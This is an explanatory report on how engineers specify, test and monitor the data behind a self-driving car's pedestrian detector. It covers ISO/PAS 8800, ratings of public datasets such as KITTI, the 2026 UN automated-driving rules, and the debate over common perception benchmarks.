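For example, a car might drive itself in town at up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk. One hazard is that it fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk. The car needs about 28 metres to stop, so engineers might require the detector to find any pedestrian in or near the lane at least 35 metres away. A safety assessment that also takes the lidar into account might allow the detector to fail in one dusk encounter out of 1,000.

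The engineers then turn this into requirements for the data. They can do so by going through guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", a method that Abbaspour and colleagues recommend. For dusk, "no" might lead them to find that the data has no people in dark coats, "less" that it has few people beyond 30 metres, and "wrong" that annotators labelled some distant pedestrians as posts. The requirement could then specify how many different pedestrians to record at dusk with the car's own camera, at what distances and in what clothing, and how many annotators check each label.

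The test set has to cover the operational design domain, but a random sample of it would be a poor choice. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dusk encounters without a failure. If 4% of encounters happen at dusk, a random sample would need 75,000 encounters to include that many. It is cheaper to record extra encounters at dusk and report the result separately. A single overall figure would also hide the problem. If the detector fails in 5% of dusk encounters and 0.1% of the others, its overall failure rate is

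$$0.04\times5\%+0.96\times0.1\%\approx0.3\%,$$

so it finds 99.7% of pedestrians in time and still misses the dusk limit by a factor of 50.

ISO/PAS 8800 separates dataset verification, which confirms that the dataset meets its specification, from validation, which confirms that it suits its intended use. Verification might confirm, for example, that the dataset contains 3,000 separate, fully labelled encounters with pedestrians at dusk. If all 3,000 pedestrians wore light-coloured summer clothes and the specification had no clothing requirement, the dataset would pass verification but should fail validation.

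The engineers also have to set the acceptance threshold before the test. With one failure in 3,000 encounters, the measured rate is a third of the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.16%, so the detector fails the test even though it may be good enough. The company can collect more encounters under a rule it chose beforehand. If it retrains the detector to fix the failure, it needs new encounters to test it on.

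Monitoring continues after the sale. The car can record each time the lidar finds a pedestrian whom the camera detects late or not at all, although it can't report a pedestrian it never detected. Abbaspour and colleagues also suggest watching for falling confidence and for changes in the features the network calculates from its images. These signals are available immediately but don't measure errors, so the company also needs to label some of the new recordings. It should also check its assumptions about when and where the cars are used. If dusk accounts for 8% of encounters instead of the expected 4%, the same detector will miss twice as many pedestrians at dusk as the company expected.

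### Requirements that are easy to check

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate their method with three sample requirements. A real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames, the training and validation sets for one task must have at least 10,000 fully annotated images, and the pedestrian data must include samples that are no more than 70% hidden. When they check the limits, a dataset of 11,000 images passes if all are annotated but fails if only 9,500 are, and a pedestrian sample passes at 70.0% hidden but fails at 70.1%.

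These checks catch real mistakes, such as 1,500 images that never reached the annotators. But a company could meet all three requirements with 10,000 images of the same street at noon, and learn nothing about how its system performs at dusk. Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but they don't show how to calculate this. The 70% limit on occlusion could even work against safety, because a child who steps out from behind a van is more than 70% hidden at first.

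Engineers can simulate scenes for which they have no recordings. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, built a lidar test set for one ISO 21448 scenario, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes on a motorway and reveals a slower one. They simulated it in 21 combinations of weather and time of day, including sunset and night, and stored the data in KITTI's format so that existing detectors could read it. The test set has 547 frames, about 26 per combination, all showing the same manoeuvre. That may be enough to reveal a weakness but not to estimate a failure rate. The test set would not help with a camera that misses pedestrians at dusk, because all the labelled objects are cars and a lidar, unlike a camera, emits its own light.

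### What public driving datasets document

Abbaspour and colleagues also rated public datasets on the nine properties that ISO/PAS 8800 lists for safe data. They rated a property "explicit" if the dataset's publication documents evidence for it, and "partial" if the publication gives some evidence but not enough for an audit.

| Property | Evidence required | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
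| Accuracy | Labelling rules, checks or a measured label error | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Completeness | Targets for coverage | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Data match the real scene | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | A policy for splitting the data and a search for overlap | Partial | None | None |
| Integrity | Protection against corrupted data | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
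| Representativeness | Comparison with the intended conditions of use | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality | A plan for ageing data | None | Partial | Partial |
| Traceability | Records that let others reconstruct how the data was used | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective, repeatable evaluation | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

The ratings measure how well the datasets are documented rather than how good they are. KITTI gets the same rating for completeness as the other two datasets, although it has no night or rain data and they have both. The pattern in the ratings is still plausible, because the documentation for all three datasets covers what researchers need to repeat an experiment but much less of what a safety engineer needs, such as label error rates and coverage.

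The lack of evidence that training and test data are independent has practical consequences. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study which found that the training and test recordings in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 were often made in the same places. When the researchers separated the data by location, systems that draw road maps from sensor data scored significantly lower.

For KITTI, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, verification consists mainly of checking the sensors' calibration and timing, how the reference answers were constructed and how the data were divided. Validation shows that the dataset works for its intended use of comparing perception methods under the conditions it contains. Developers usually judge a result against a baseline or the leaderboard, but in a safety case the hazard determines the limit.

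### KITTI and GTSRB against a checklist

A safety engineer who wanted to use KITTI or GTSRB as evidence for the car in the example would need at least the following.

| Item | KITTI | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Documented origin | Met. The makers describe the car, sensors and places, and name 22 labellers | Met. The makers describe the roads, months and selection rules |
| Coverage | Not met. One region, no night, rain or snow | Not met. Daytime only, 43 of the 70 sign classes recorded |
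| Label quality | Partly met. Published corrections, but no measured error rate | Partly met. One person relabelled the whole test set and agreed with 99.22% of the labels |
| Independence | Partly met. Separate recordings, but the same car and area | Partly met. Separate signs, but the same ten hours of driving |
| Version control | Partly met. A dated log of changes without version numbers | Partly met. Two contest test sets, so each result must name the one used |
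| Licence for commercial use | Not met | The company would have to confirm the terms with the organisers |

The agreement figure for GTSRB is only a rough check on the labels, because it comes from the contest between people and programs, in which every disagreement with a label counted as the person's error.

Version control matters because test data can change. KITTI's maintainers replaced a broken test image in July 2012, and they promise to remove recordings immediately if people shown in them object. Two teams could therefore report scores for the same benchmark after testing on slightly different data.

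The licence alone would stop most companies from using KITTI, which forbids commercial use and describes its data as "for academic use only". *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) explains how this problem shaped an industry benchmark. Many public datasets have non-commercial licences, and it is unclear whether a supplier that quotes its benchmark result in a bid to a carmaker is using the data commercially. The benchmark's organisers therefore seek explicit permission for each dataset.

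### The law in October 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members voted on identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement, such as Japan and Britain, accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

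The version under the 1958 agreement, which will become UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so the earliest date is late January 2027.

The rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer does this with a safety case and an audited safety management system, and the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. A required score on a public benchmark would not fit this approach. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and road tests. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that it must show that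 its test environments are credible and must keep monitoring the cars after sale.

How much evidence is enough remains an open question. A guide to the evidence was still a draft before a meeting in September, according to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The working group also expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to the same website.

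The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging the manufacturer's validation results, including those from simulation.

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify an accuracy figure or a dataset, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

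These duties apply only indirectly to vehicles under EU type approval, because the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The new dates matter less to carmakers than the content of future vehicle rules.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe. No federal standard sets a pass mark for a self-driving car's perception. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. The June vote did not change American law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each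 country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the rules, and can notify the forum if it finds it can't adopt them.

US rules include fixed tests of how a car behaves. NHTSA's 2024 emergency braking standard requires cars to brake for a pedestrian dummy on a test track, in daylight and in the dark. A car passes if it avoids the dummy, regardless of how its detector would score on recorded images.

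### The dispute over a common public test

Supporters of a common test want results that outsiders can compare. Hoss and colleagues found no shared method for testing perception on real roads, so two manufacturers can each call their perception good enough using different scenes, measures and reference data. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes uniform performance requirements and testing because fragmented approaches have caused confusion and extra work. In *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 王 (2026) reports for a state-run news site that China's planned mandatory standard goes further, at least on paper, by adding standardised test scenarios to the UN approach.

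MLPerf Automotive, which Shojaei and colleagues developed with chip makers including Nvidia, Qualcomm and Arm, is the closest thing to a common industry test of perception. It measures how quickly each supplier's hardware runs the same trained networks. The main figure for the driving tasks is the time within which 99.9% of the answers arrive, a delay that KITTI's average precision does not measure. For one object detector on large images, this was 592 milliseconds on a reference graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about eight metres.

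To pass MLPerf Automotive, a supplier's version of a network only has to reach 99% or 99.9% of the original's accuracy, depending on the task. It can pass even if it misses every object the original missed, so the benchmark does not test whether a detector is good enough for the road. Carmakers have begun to include the benchmark in their requests to suppliers, which is reasonable for choosing a chip.

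Opponents of a fixed test argue that developers will tune their systems to it. Shojaei and colleagues evidently expect this, since their stricter category bans retraining, stored answers and preparing the images in ways that exploit knowledge of the benchmark. These bans work because every supplier runs the same network. In a contest between detectors, the organisers would have to let teams train their own, and teams could then make choices that help only on the test.

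A second objection, which is harder to meet, is that a public recording tests only the software, because the images come from someone else's camera. Hoss and colleagues define a perception system as the sensors, their positions on the car and the software. A company that runs its detector on KITTI learns how the detector handles images taken from the roof of a station wagon in Karlsruhe. If the company retrains the detector to suit those images, it is no longer testing the network in its own car.

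UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, which predate the new regulation, partly avoid both problems. As Hoss and colleagues describe them, the rules list the kinds of scene to test, such as a pedestrian or motorcycle near the edge of the area the sensors must cover. An independent technical service then chooses the exact positions and speeds. The manufacturer knows what kind of test to expect but can't tune the system to its details, and the car uses its own sensors.

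Like a driver's eye test, such a test can disqualify a system but can't prove that it is safe. If a car brakes for a dummy in 20 out of 20 runs at dusk, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, far above the one in 1,000 in the example. Only the manufacturer is likely to have thousands of dusk encounters recorded with the right sensors, and it also decides which of them go into the safety case. Reviewers therefore need a way to check that selection. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft UN rules, notes that authorities may require audits, demonstrations or additional tests. A reviewer who doubts the dusk data could use that power to choose the streets and evenings for a new test.
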